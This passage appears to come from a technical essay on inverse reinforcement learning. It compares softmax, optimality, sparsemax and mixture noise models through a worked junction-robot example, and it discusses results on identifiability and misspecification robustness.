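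A less obvious drawback of fixing β and bounding the reward is that the likelihood favours rewards with large gaps between actions. With β = 1, ten steps north favour a reward ten times the true one by about 160 to 1. For two actions with gap g, the likelihood of N correct choices is roughly exp(−N e^(−βg)), which is close to 0 when βg is well below log N and close to 1 when it is well above. After 1,000 steps with β = 1, the data almost rule out any gap below about 5. The corridor's true gap is 0.1, which would need a β of around 70 to remain plausible. If the observer allows each exit's value to be between −10 and 10, the best fit puts north at 10 and the other three at −10.

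The robot's behavior shows only that north is its best option. An argmax agent always picks its best option, however small the margin, whereas a softmax agent does so reliably only when the margin is large. By assuming softmax, the observer has mistaken the robot's consistency for a strong preference for north.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

A preference for large gaps is older than the softmax in this field: Ng and Russell used it to choose among the rewards that make a policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lays out their method for a finite set of states. Write a₁ for the action that the policy takes in each state, P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under it, and P_a for the matrix under another action a. The policy is optimal for a vector of state rewards R if and only if, for every other action a,

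(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the agent keeps following its policy. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

To choose one of the many vectors that satisfy this, the programme maximises

Σ_s [ Q(s, observed action) − highest Q(s, other action) ] − c Σ_s |R(s)|

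with every reward between −R_max and R_max. The bound is necessary because the gap could otherwise grow without limit, just as it does under a softmax. The penalty, with weight c, pushes most rewards to exactly zero. Both the objective and the constraints can be written in linear form, so a standard solver finds the optimum.

Suppose each exit of the junction leads straight to a place with its own reward between −10 and 10. If c is below 1/3, the linear programme gives north 10 and the other three exits −10. If c is between 1/3 and 1, north gets 10 and the others get 0, because the penalty for lowering three rewards now outweighs the gain from a wider gap. If c is above 1, all four rewards are 0. These are the same patterns that the softmax produced under bounds and under a vanishing absolute-value penalty. With several states, the two methods can differ. The linear programme adds up the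 gaps, so it can trade a large gap in one state for a tiny one in another, while the limiting softmax maximises the smallest gap.

Ng and Russell explicitly use a preference for a large gap to break ties between rewards that the data cannot distinguish. With a softmax, the same preference comes from the likelihood, so it looks like evidence.

### What the untaken exits leave open

How much could an observer learn from a perfectly optimal agent without a rule of this kind? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer by counting. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. An agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus takes every action with some probability, and those probabilities supply n × (k − 1) independent equations. Any reward that fits must have the form

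R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s′) ]

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and v can be any function of the state. Only the n values of v remain free.

The theorem requires every π(a|s) to be positive. If the agent never takes a particular action, the logarithm of that action's probability is minus infinity and the formula gives no finite reward. For a deterministic agent, we get inequalities instead of equations: the action it takes is at least as good as each of the others. The three inequalities at the junction hold whether the pit is worth −10, −1,000 or 0.5. Cao and colleagues note that the reward for the chosen action can be any positive number, or even infinite, as long as the other actions get zero.

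As with the slippery path along the pit's edge, the observer can learn more by giving the robot a different choice. Suppose the robot can either leave with nothing or pull a lever that gives it the coin with probability 1 − p and drops it into the pit with probability p. If it pulls the lever when p is 1/12 and declines when p is 1/10, the pit must be worth between −11 and −9. A softmax fits an argmax agent's abrupt switch badly, but the switch is useful here because it marks the point of indifference. For agents with an entropy bonus, Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to an added constant. They contrast this with earlier work by Amin and Singh (2016), which needs no entropy bonus and uses suitably chosen environments to recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant and a scale factor.

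The optimality model is right for an argmax robot. It keeps every reward consistent with the observed choices and discards the rest, and its likelihood doesn't depend on how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives.

### One exploratory step under the optimality model

With the exploration rate restored to 0.1, suppose the robot visits the junction ten times. It goes north on the first six visits, west into the pit on the seventh, and north on the last three. Under the true reward, the optimality model gives each step north a probability of 1 and the step west a probability of 0. The likelihood is the product of all ten probabilities, so it is 0. The posterior probability of the true reward is therefore also 0, whatever the prior was, and no later evidence can raise it. An epsilon-greedy model would give the same ten steps a probability of about 0.012.

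About 54% of ten-step records contain at least one exit other than north, and almost all 100-step records do.

The only rewards not ruled out are those under which north and west tie for best. If the observer assumes the robot picks at random among tied actions, a reward that makes the coin and the pit equally good, and better than the other exits, has a likelihood of 1 in 1,024. A reward of zero everywhere, under which all four exits tie, has a likelihood of about 1 in a million. The best-fitting hypothesis is therefore that the robot likes the pit exactly as much as the coin. Under a continuous prior, exact ties have probability zero, so every reward is ruled out and Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero.

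The linear programme has a problem at an earlier stage, because it takes a policy as its input and someone has to decide which action the robot takes in each state when it isn't acting randomly. Picking the most frequent action works at a junction the robot visits ten times, but not in a state it visits once and leaves by a random step. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest turning the constraints into a soft penalty for problems with continuous states, in case no reward makes the observed policy optimal.

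Gleave and Toyer say that an advantage of the entropy bonus is that every set of demonstrations has nonzero probability under the model, even if no interesting reward makes it optimal. But this also makes the best-fitting β sensitive to single falls, which is why it was erratic in the 40-step records. Here, one fall in ten steps lowers the best-fitting β for the true reward from infinity to 0.14.

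### Sparsemax: a noise model that allows zeros

Sparsemax falls between a deterministic policy and a softmax. It spreads probability over the good actions and gives the bad ones exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced it for classifiers in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It treats the scores as a point in space and finds the nearest valid probability distribution, which often lies on the boundary of the set of valid distributions, where some probabilities are zero.

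Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, derived the same rule for agents that act over time. They replaced the usual entropy in the maximum-causal-entropy objective with a version of Tsallis entropy:

W(π) = ½ E[ Σₜ γᵗ (1 − π(aₜ|sₜ)) ]

In a single state this comes to ½(1 − Σ_a π(a)²), or half the chance that two independent draws from the policy differ. An agent that maximises reward plus αW follows the policy

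π(a|s) = max( Q(s, a)/α − τ(s), 0 )

The threshold τ(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The Q-values include the future entropy bonus, as soft Q-values do, but at the junction they equal Q* for any α up to 1.

To find which exits get positive probability (the support), sort them from best to worst and keep the i-th exit if 1 + i × Q/α exceeds the running total of Q/α down to that exit. With α = 1:

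| i | Exit | Q/α | 1 + i × Q/α | Running total | In the support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | East | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 3 | South | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | No |
| 4 | West | −10 | −39 | −8.1 | No |

The threshold is the total over the support minus 1, divided by the number of exits in the support, which gives (1.9 − 1)/2 = 0.45. The robot therefore goes north with probability 0.55 and east with probability 0.45, and never takes the other exits. A softmax with β = 1 would send it south 16% of the time.

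Lee and colleagues object that the softmax gives too much probability to actions an expert would never take, especially when there are many of them. Some Atari games, for example, have 18 actions. If one action is better than each of the others by 1, the softmax with β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.14, while sparsemax with α = 1 gives it a probability of 1.

Sparsemax removes this divergence for argmax agents. Martins and Astudillo show that it puts all its probability on the best option at a nonzero temperature, when α is no larger than the gap between the best option and the second best. At the junction, this happens once α falls to 0.1. The likelihood of any number of steps north is then exactly 1, and lowering α further doesn't improve it, so the data set an upper limit on α but can't distinguish between values below it. If the observer fixes α and infers the reward, every reward whose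 gaps are at least α fits perfectly, and larger gaps don't raise the likelihood. The choice of α still matters. With α = 1, the true reward gives ten steps north a probability of only about 1 in 400, because its smallest gap is below 1.

### The Brier score and random steps into the pit

Each entropy goes with a way of scoring predictions. Imagine a forecaster who must predict the agent's actions knowing only its average features, while an adversary picks the true policy from all those that match these averages. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual action, the safest forecast is the one with maximum ordinary entropy. Lee and colleagues prove that maximum causal Tsallis entropy is the safest forecast when the penalty is the Brier score:

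½ Σ_b (1{b = a} − π(b|s))²

where a is the action taken and 1{b = a} is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. The logarithmic penalty for an event with forecast probability zero is infinite, so a cautious forecaster never uses zero. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so zeros are affordable. For the ten-step record with one fall, a forecast of "always north" has a total Brier score of 1, hardly worse than the 0.94 of the true epsilon-greedy probabilities. Its logarithmic penalty is infinite, against 4.4 for the true probabilities.

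Sparsemax therefore fails as a likelihood for the exploring robot, just as the optimality model does. With α = 1 and the true reward, it gives a step into the pit probability zero. That probability becomes positive only when α is above 40, and a robot with an α that large would go north only about 27% of the time.

Martins and Astudillo saw the same problem in classification, where one label with probability zero wipes out the likelihood of the whole sample. They replaced the likelihood with a new loss, which is convex and always finite:

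L = −z_a + ½ Σ (z_b² − τ²) + ½

Here z is Q/α, a is the action taken and the sum runs over the support. This loss grows in proportion to how bad the observed action is, so it brings back the softmax's bias towards mild pits. With α = 1, the loss for a fall is 11.2 if the pit is worth −10 and 2.2 if it is worth −1, while the loss for a step north is the same in both cases. The exploring robot falls in once every 40 visits, so the average loss per visit is 0.225 lower under the false hypothesis that the pit is mild. Using the Brier score on the predicted policy avoids this. Falling in is outside the support under both hypotheses, so they predict the same policy and get the same score.

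Lee and colleagues instead fit rewards by requiring the model's average features to match the demonstrator's. Suppose the features record which exit the robot took. The model must then send the robot into the pit 2.5% of the time, and a sparsemax policy can do so only if the pit's Q-value is above the threshold. With α = 1, the fitted Q-values of the corridor, the way out and the pit are all 0.9 below north's. The observer again concludes that the three wrong exits are equally bad.

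Lee and colleagues' imitation algorithm earned higher average returns than existing methods in four simulated control tasks. Those results show how well a machine can copy a demonstrator, but an observer could get them with a reward that is wrong about the pit. Martins and Astudillo also mention a simpler repair, adding a small constant to every sparsemax probability and rescaling, but they didn't use it because the resulting loss isn't convex.

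## The case for keeping the softmax model

The softmax gets the exploring robot's step probabilities badly wrong, but this does harm only if it changes the answer to the observer's question. It can do so when the observer is judging how bad the pit is, and the observer can then become ever more certain of the wrong answer. But many observers only want to know what the robot is heading for, and it goes north 37 times as often as it takes any other exit, so the bad fit need not mislead them.

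*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) supports this defence mathematically. Its main result for the softmax implies that an observer who wrongly assumes a softmax will still infer the right optimal behaviour from an epsilon-greedy agent, given unlimited data and a free choice of rewards.

### When a wrong model gives a right answer

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The agent has a true reward R* and follows the policy g(R*), where g might be the epsilon-greedy rule. The observer assumes another function f, such as the softmax, and eventually settles on a reward R_H for which

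f(R_H) = g(R*)

So a softmax agent with the reward R_H would behave exactly as the real agent does. The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, where the observer must choose what counts as equivalent.

The definition has three more conditions. The observer must get an equivalent reward when the agent actually follows f. f and g must differ, since otherwise nothing is misspecified. And f must be able to produce every policy that g can produce, so that a matching R_H always exists. This last requirement is called the image condition, because a function's image is the set of its outputs.

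Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. At the junction, changing the pit's reward from −10 to −1 meets the weaker standard because north is still the best exit. It fails the stronger one because a robot that went north 60% of the time and into the pit 40% of the time would do better than one that always went south if the pit were worth −1, but much worse if it were worth −10.

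Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. One is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The third is potential shaping, which adds a term that cancels out over time:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. For example, the robot could receive an extra 18 for entering the corridor and pay 20 on leaving it. With γ = 0.9 the later payment is worth 18 at the junction, so the Q-value of going east stays at 0.9.

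### Why random steps don't hide the best action

Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax observer will infer a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever β the observer assumes, if the agent takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. They also prove that no other kind of agent meets their definition.

In the proof, the observer can reproduce the agent's policy by taking the logarithm of each action's probability, dividing by β and using the results as Q-values. The Bellman equation then gives a reward with those Q-values. A softmax policy's most frequent actions are always those with the highest Q-values. R_H reproduces the agent's policy, so the agent's most frequent actions are optimal under R_H. By assumption they are also optimal under R*, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

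An epsilon-greedy agent meets both conditions for any ε strictly between 0 and 1, as long as it divides its greedy steps equally among actions tied for best.

At the junction, the observer needs Q-values that make north 37 times as likely as each of the other three exits. North's Q-value must therefore exceed each of the others by (ln 37)/β, or about 3.61/β.

| Exit | True action gap | Inferred gap (β = 1) | Inferred gap (β = 10) |
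|---|---|---|---|
| North (coin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East (corridor) | 0.1 | 3.61 | 0.36 |
| South (way out) | 1 | 3.61 | 0.36 |
| West (pit) | 11 | 3.61 | 0.36 |

The inferred reward correctly identifies north as the best action but is wrong about almost everything else. In general, the inferred gap between the best action and the others is ln(1 + n(1 − ε)/ε)/β, which depends on the exploration rate and the number of actions but not on the agent's values. With 18 actions instead of four, the same ε would give a larger gap of 5.09/β, so the observer would think the agent cared more about its choices when it had more actions available.

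The softmax model tolerates this because it uses more information than the weaker standard requires. Its Q-values encode how often the agent takes each action, while the optimal policies depend only on which action has the highest Q-value. Errors in the noise model can therefore distort the gaps between Q-values without changing which action is best. The optimality model uses only the set of optimal actions, so it lacks this extra information, and Skalse and Abate prove that it is not robust to any misspecification at all.

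The theorem also covers agents that look nothing like a softmax, such as a robot that goes north 40% of the time and into the pit 30% of the time. This is useful to someone who doesn't know what kind of mistakes an agent makes. An observer who assumed an epsilon-greedy rule with a fixed ε could not claim the same protection, because that rule can produce only a few policies in each state and would violate the image condition for most agents. (In practice an epsilon-greedy likelihood would still favour the most frequent action at the junction, so the difference is partly a matter of what the definition allows.)

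### If the ranking of policies has to be right

Under the stronger standard, the softmax model can safely be wrong only about β. If the agent follows a softmax with β = 10 and the observer assumes β = 1, the inferred rewards are ten times too large. This is harmless because multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change how it ranks policies. The true β can even vary with the reward, for instance if the agent is more careful when the stakes are high, but it must be the same in every state within a task.

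An epsilon-greedy agent fails this test. No rescaling makes the true gaps of 0.1, 1 and 11 equal, yet under the inferred reward "always go east" is as good as "always fall into the pit". In a finite record, the three exits will usually differ in frequency, but only by chance. If the robot goes east 22 times, south 25 times and into the pit 28 times in 1,000 visits, an unrestricted softmax observer would conclude that the pit is the second-best exit.

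How much this matters depends on how the inferred values are used. The lever yields either the northern coin or a fall into the pit, and the robot prefers leaving with nothing once the chance of a fall exceeds 1/11. A planner using the inferred values, under which the pit is no worse than leaving with nothing, would pull the lever even if the chance of a fall were 99%. The weaker standard covers only optimal behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and that environment doesn't include the lever.

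### Zeros, ties and short records

The theorem excludes argmax policies because they give some actions probability zero. Skalse and Abate think this restriction is often unnecessary. They argue that a sensible algorithm should treat an action that never appears in its data as rare, in which case the proof still holds. They expect algorithms to behave this way but do not prove it.

The example of the argmax robot at the junction supports keeping the softmax model. Fitting the model with penalties, bounds or gradient descent gives, in each case, a reward that makes north the best exit, which is enough for the weaker standard.

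Ties are a separate problem. Suppose the corridor's coin were worth 10/9, so that going east and going north both had a Q-value of 1. If the program broke ties by picking the first action on its list, and north came before east, its greedy choice would always be north. The robot would then go east on only 2.5% of its visits, as often as it falls into the pit. East would be one of the best actions but not one of the most frequent, so the condition would fail and the observer would infer that going east is a mistake.

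In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate discuss agents with several acceptable policies. They suggest assuming that the agent chooses between them by a fixed rule, which the observer doesn't need to know, and requiring robustness to every possible rule. The softmax model fails that requirement for epsilon-greedy agents, because "always pick the first" is one such rule. The resulting error is mild, though, because every policy that is optimal under the inferred reward is also optimal under the true one. A planner that ignores the corridor therefore loses nothing at the junction.

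The assumption of unlimited data is more demanding. The theorem covers a robot that explores on 99% of its steps. Such a robot would take its best action, going north, 25.75% of the time and each other exit 24.75% of the time, and telling these rates apart reliably would take tens of thousands of visits. Even with ε = 0.1, if the robot visits a state only once, an observer who can choose any rewards has just one action to judge from. That action looks like the robot's best, and in a state with four actions this is wrong 7.5% of the time.

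Short records are also the reason a wrong β can hurt results in experiments even though it is harmless in theory. With few observations, the observer relies on a prior and a limited set of rewards, and β determines how much weight each observed mistake gets relative to them.

### Two candidates and no exact match

The theorem also requires that some reward reproduce the agent's policy exactly. An observer who can choose any reward can always find one, but most observers restrict the choice, for example by assuming that reward depends on only a few features or by comparing only a handful of hypotheses.

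Suppose the observer considers two sets of Q-values for north, east, south and west. The true candidate is (1, 0.9, 0, −10). The false one is (0.9, 1, 0, −1), which makes the corridor the best exit and the pit only mildly bad. Each candidate gets its own best-fitting β, so that the comparison is as favorable to the softmax model as possible.

| | Robot | True candidate (β = 0.47) | False candidate (β = 1.66) |
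|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.925 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| East | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| South | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| West | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Loss per step (nats) | 0.35 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

The false candidate's log-likelihood is higher than the true one's by about 0.08 nats per step. After 100 typical steps, the odds in its favour are more than 4,000 to 1, so the observer concludes that the robot prefers the corridor to every other exit, even though it enters the corridor only once in 40 visits.

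This happens because the false candidate ranks the wrong action best and also gives the pit a milder penalty. It therefore assigns more probability to the occasional falls, which accounts for 0.052 nats of its advantage. Steps north add another 0.050 nats, because the milder penalty allows a higher β and so leaves more probability for the two exits with coins, while steps south reduce the advantage.

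If the false candidate had only swapped the values of north and east and kept the pit at −10, the true one would have won at any β, by 0.09β nats per step. A third candidate, (1, 0.9, 0, −1), would have beaten both of the others with a loss of 0.82, and the observer would have inferred the best exit correctly. Fixing a single β for both of the original candidates doesn't reliably help, because the true one wins only if β is below about 0.7.

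The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates the image condition. A softmax over either candidate, true or false, can't make three unequal exits equally likely, whatever β is. No R_H satisfies f(R_H) = g(R*), so the observer has to choose the better of two poor fits, a choice the theorem doesn't cover.

Skalse and Abate consider restricted sets of rewards in their 2023 paper, and their definition for this case requires the image condition to hold within the restricted set. But they state that robustness over all rewards carries over to any smaller set, and conclude that restrictions don't change the problem significantly. The two candidate rewards are a counterexample. Under the weaker standard, the softmax model is robust to epsilon-greedy behaviour over all rewards but not within this pair, because the pair excludes the rewards that could reproduce the robot's policy.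 The claim needs the extra assumption that the image condition holds within the smaller set.

A later result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) avoids the difficulty. It describes the tolerated agents as those that act like a softmax agent with a slightly altered reward, which must stay within the observer's set. With two candidate rewards, there are only four ways to map the set into itself, and none of them makes a softmax agent act like the robot.

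Restrictions can rule out an exact match even when they are true. Suppose the observer correctly assumes that entering the corridor gives a reward of 0, and that leaving with nothing is worth 0 both at the junction and in the corridor. The values of the two coins and the pit are unknown. At the junction, the robot goes east and south equally often, which implies that the corridor's coin is worth 0. In the corridor, the robot takes that coin 95% of the time, which implies that it is worth 2.94/β. An unrestricted observer could reconcile the two by inferring a penalty of about 2.65/β for entering the corridor, but this observer's assumptions rule that out.

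If the observer sees both places equally often and sets β to 1, the best compromise is a value of 5.4 for the northern coin, 2.6 for the corridor's coin and 1.7 for the pit. North is still the best exit, so the observer doesn't always infer the wrong favourite when the image condition fails. But the observer thinks that falling into the pit is better than leaving with nothing. The two-candidate example shows that a worse error is possible, but not how common it is.

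### Small changes to the policy or the discount factor

In their 2024 work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate replace the either-or test of equivalence used so far with a distance between rewards. It runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that an agent loses little by optimising one reward instead of the other.

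They then ask what happens if the agent's policy is always close to the one the observer's model predicts. A small difference in policy leads to a small error in the inferred reward only if the model predicts clearly different policies for very different rewards. They prove that no continuous behavioural model does this for every reward, and the softmax and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

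When rewards are tiny, opposite goals can produce nearly the same behavior. If we divide the robot's Q-values by 1,000 and set β to 1, a softmax robot takes each exit about 25% of the time. Reversing the sign of every Q-value reverses the ranking of all policies but changes no probability by more than half a percentage point. An observer with a slightly wrong noise model could easily confuse the two sets of values.

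Skalse and Abate prove that ruling out tiny rewards by fixing the reward's overall size doesn't help. A large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, plus a tiny remainder that determines the ranking.

These are worst cases. The exploring robot goes north 90 percentage points more often than it takes any other exit, so a small error in the estimated policy can't change which action ranks first. But the order of the other exits is as fragile as the theorem suggests, because the robot takes them equally often and any error will decide how they rank.

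Skalse and Abate found the same sensitivity to the discount factor. The corridor with an extra 18 on entry and a charge of 20 on exit shows why. With γ = 0.9, the robot behaves identically with and without these payments, so nobody can tell the two rewards apart by watching it. With γ = 0.89, going east is worth 0.89 without the payments and 1.09 with them, so the payments change which exit is best. Larger payments would do the same for an even smaller difference in γ. A wrong transition function is just as harmful. In one of Skalse and Abate's gridworlds, two rewards are identical if the floor is slippery and exact opposites if it isn't.

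Replacing the softmax would not remove these problems. The result for the discount factor applies to any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. This includes epsilon-greedy models, because shaping doesn't alter the action gaps. A defender of the softmax can reasonably say that being unsure of γ is a more serious problem for an observer than getting the shape of the noise wrong.

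### Why maximum causal entropy is in a weaker position

Many algorithms use the maximum-causal-entropy model instead of the softmax over Q*, and the defence works less well for them. Under the stronger standard the two models are equally limited, because maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight α on the entropy bonus. Under the weaker standard, Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the agents that maximum causal entropy can handle. The condition is that, for each policy the agent might follow, some reward has the right optimal policies and also makes that policy the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

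An agent with an entropy bonus doesn't always take the best action most often, as its preference for the corridor at α = 1 showed. An observer who assumes this model may therefore attribute a frequent action to the entropy bonus when the agent took it for the reward.

This can reverse the inferred goal of an epsilon-greedy agent, even with unlimited data and a free choice of rewards. Suppose the north exit leads to a hall where the robot pulls one of four levers at every step, forever. The other three exits end the episode. The robot's best plan is to enter the hall and keep pulling the lever with the highest reward. It explores with ε = 0.1, as before. Let γ be 0.99 and α be 1.

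The observer sees the robot go north 37 times as often as it takes any other exit, so the soft Q-value of north must be 3.61 higher than the others. But the soft value of the hall includes a bonus for the choices still to come. At each pull, the soft value exceeds the value of the favourite lever by ln(40/37), or 0.078. Over an endless series of pulls, this adds up to 0.078/(1 − 0.99), or 7.8, which is 7.7 when discounted back to the junction. Without the bonus, the value of north is 4.1 below that of the other exits, so the observer concludes that a robot interested only in reward would avoid the hall.

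With γ = 0.9 the bonus at the junction would be only 0.7, and the observer would correctly identify the best exit. A softmax observer identifies it correctly in both cases, because the softmax over Q* has no bonus for future choices, so the observer attributes the whole gap of 3.61/β to reward.

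## The case for modelling random steps separately

In the two-candidate example, the softmax observer chose the wrong reward largely because a single β had to account for both the steady steps north and the rare falls into the pit. A mixture model accounts for them separately by treating each action as either value-driven or, with probability λ, random. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses its actions this way, so the simplest mixture is the true model for such an agent.

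### The exact epsilon-greedy likelihood

Suppose each candidate reward has one best action in every state, and k of the N observed steps match it. The epsilon-greedy likelihood is then

P(D | R) = (1 − ε + ε/n)^k × (ε/n)^(N − k)

The observer only has to count how often the agent's steps match each candidate best action. At the junction with ε = 0.1, a step north multiplies the odds of "north is best" against "east is best" by 37, and a step east divides them by 37. A step south or into the pit leaves them unchanged.

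The observer doesn't need to know ε exactly. The robot goes north 90 percentage points more often than east, so the average evidence per step for north is 0.9 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the observer assigns to the best action and to each other action. This is positive for any assumed ε between 0 and 1, but a wrong value changes how fast the odds move. If the observer assumes ε = 0.01, an unlucky first step east counts 397 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, instead of 37 to 1.

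Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a likelihood of this kind for an observer who chooses which states to ask an expert about. The likelihood gives each greedy action in a state the same probability and each other action a second, usually lower, probability. They proved that the chance of settling on the wrong candidate goes to zero as the observer asks more questions, provided that the observer doesn't underestimate the noise. Their proof covers candidates with a single best action in each state. For ties, they used a more cautious update based only on the total probability of the best actions.

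An observer with no idea of ε can average over it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this with a slightly different definition, in which ε is the chance of taking some action other than the best. (The junction robot's ε is then 0.075.) With a uniform prior on ε and one best action per state, the average has a closed form:

P(D | R) = (n − 1)^−(N − k) / [ (N + 1) × C(N, k) ]

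where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of N. For 40 steps in the robot's typical proportions, this favours "north is best" over "east is best" by about 600 trillion to 1.

Orseau and colleagues wanted to decide whether a moving object is better described as an agent with a goal or as a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They steered a triangle around a gridworld containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The agent description still scored 11.5 nats better than the device description, because the detours could count as errors under the epsilon-greedy likelihood.

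Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description had a total loss of 92 nats, much worse than the device description's 64. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, its loss fell to 30. An epsilon-greedy likelihood assumes that errors are independent from step to step, so it handles scattered random steps well but fits a change of goal badly.

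### Adding a uniform share to the softmax

A richer mixture lets the value-driven steps contain errors too:

π(a|s) = (1 − λ) × exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)) + λ/n

When λ = 0, the formula is the softmax model. As β goes to infinity, the softmax part puts all its probability on the best action, so that action has probability 1 − λ + λ/n and each of the others has λ/n. This is an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = λ. Between these extremes, the formula describes an agent that often confuses nearly equal options and occasionally picks an action regardless of its value.

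The idea is older than IRL. Psychologists call the random share a lapse rate, as in the example of the child who stops paying attention. Economists call random mistakes trembles, after Reinhard Selten's work in the 1970s on games in which a player may make an unintended move by a slip of the hand. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* uses the formula above for a task with four possible actions, and describes adding a lapse rate as equivalent to epsilon-greedy choice.

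Machine-learning researchers adopted a separate term for random answers when learning from human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that 10% of answers are random, arguing that a person's chance of error doesn't fall to zero however much the two clips of behaviour being compared differ. It doesn't explain the choice of 10%, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out before fitting the share to data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, reverses the teacher's answer with a fixed probability. With two options this is the same model, since reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as replacing 10% with a coin toss.

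### Why one fall no longer decides the answer

Under the mixture, every action has a probability of at least λ/n, so each step contributes at least ln(λ/n) to the log-likelihood, whereas a softmax has no such minimum. With λ = 0.1 and four exits, the mixture's minimum is ln 0.025, or −3.69.

The mixture also gives the probability that a particular step was random, by Bayes' theorem:

P(random | a) = (λ/n) / π(a|s)

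The remaining probability, 1 − P(random | a), is the weight the step gets when the observer adjusts the reward. This is because the derivative of the mixture's logarithm with respect to the reward equals the derivative of the plain softmax's logarithm multiplied by that weight. The table gives these quantities for a single fall, with β = 2.84 and λ = 0.1.

| | Pit worth −10 | Pit worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
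| Log-probability under the softmax | −31.8 | −6.3 |
| Log-probability under the mixture | −3.69 | −3.62 |
| Probability that the fall was random | over 0.999999 | 0.94 |

One fall favours the mild pit by 126 billion to 1 under the softmax, but by only 1.07 to 1 under the mixture. Under the mixture, the steps north also favour the severe pit by just enough to cancel this. The average evidence is below 0.001 nats per step, so the observer stays undecided, which is correct for someone watching only this junction.

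The mixture also corrects the choice between the two candidates. If each candidate gets its own best β and λ, the true one fits the robot perfectly, with a loss of 0.35 nats per step, while the false one's lowest loss is 1.01. This difference of 0.66 nats gives odds of about 700 to 1 for the true candidate after ten typical steps. The uniform share doesn't improve the false candidate's fit, because that candidate makes east the best exit and so predicts more steps east than north at any β above zero. The mixture helps even if the observer keeps β at 1. The false candidate then fits better by 0.08 nats per step with λ = 0, but the true one fits better by 0.11 with λ = 0.1.

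The observer can still detect real preferences, because the floor limits the weight of each step but not the combined weight of many. If the robot entered the pit on ten visits in a row, that record would have a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion under the reward that makes the pit worth −10, and the observer would soon switch to a reward that made the pit attractive.

### A separate reliability for each action

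Both mixtures so far assume that a step is either fully value-driven or fully random. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, allow degrees in between. They had in mind taxi data, where most drivers take sensible routes but a few are inexperienced or deliberately take detours to raise the fare. Each observed action gets its own inverse temperature αₜ between 0 and 1, which serves as its reliability:

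P(aₜ | sₜ) = exp(αₜQ*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(αₜQ*(sₜ, b)), with αₜ = exp(−γₜ²)

Here γₜ is a hidden variable, not the discount factor. The choice follows a softmax with an inverse temperature of 1 when γₜ is zero, and is nearly uniform when γₜ is far from zero in either direction.

The prior on γₜ is a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−b|γₜ|). Its sharp peak at zero encourages the observer to trust most actions, and its long tails let the observer distrust a few without a large penalty. With the paper's value of b = 1.5, an action has about a 10% prior chance of a reliability below 0.1. A normal distribution with the same height at zero would put that chance at about 0.4%, so the observer would need much stronger evidence to distrust an action.

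The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimate of the reward, compute how reliable each action appears to be. An action that looks terrible under that reward gets a low expected αₜ. The exact calculation is intractable, so Zheng and colleagues approximate it with a variational method and a small amount of random sampling.
2. Given those reliabilities, re-estimate the reward with Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, so that unreliable actions have little influence.

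It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

For the first test, Zheng and colleagues generated gridworlds of various sizes with random costs and simulated demonstrators in them. They made 10% of the trajectories noisy, with an average reliability of 0.1, and gave the rest an average reliability of 0.9. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ramachandran and Amir's method or a version of their own with the normal prior. It was also better at identifying the noisy trajectories.

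The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments. Taxis carrying passengers supplied 90% of the training data. The rest came from empty taxis, which were looking for customers and had no set destination, and from drivers whom people had labelled as taking detours. The researchers then predicted routes of occupied taxis that were not in the training data. Their method's losses clustered around 0.04 nats per action, well below those of the other two methods.

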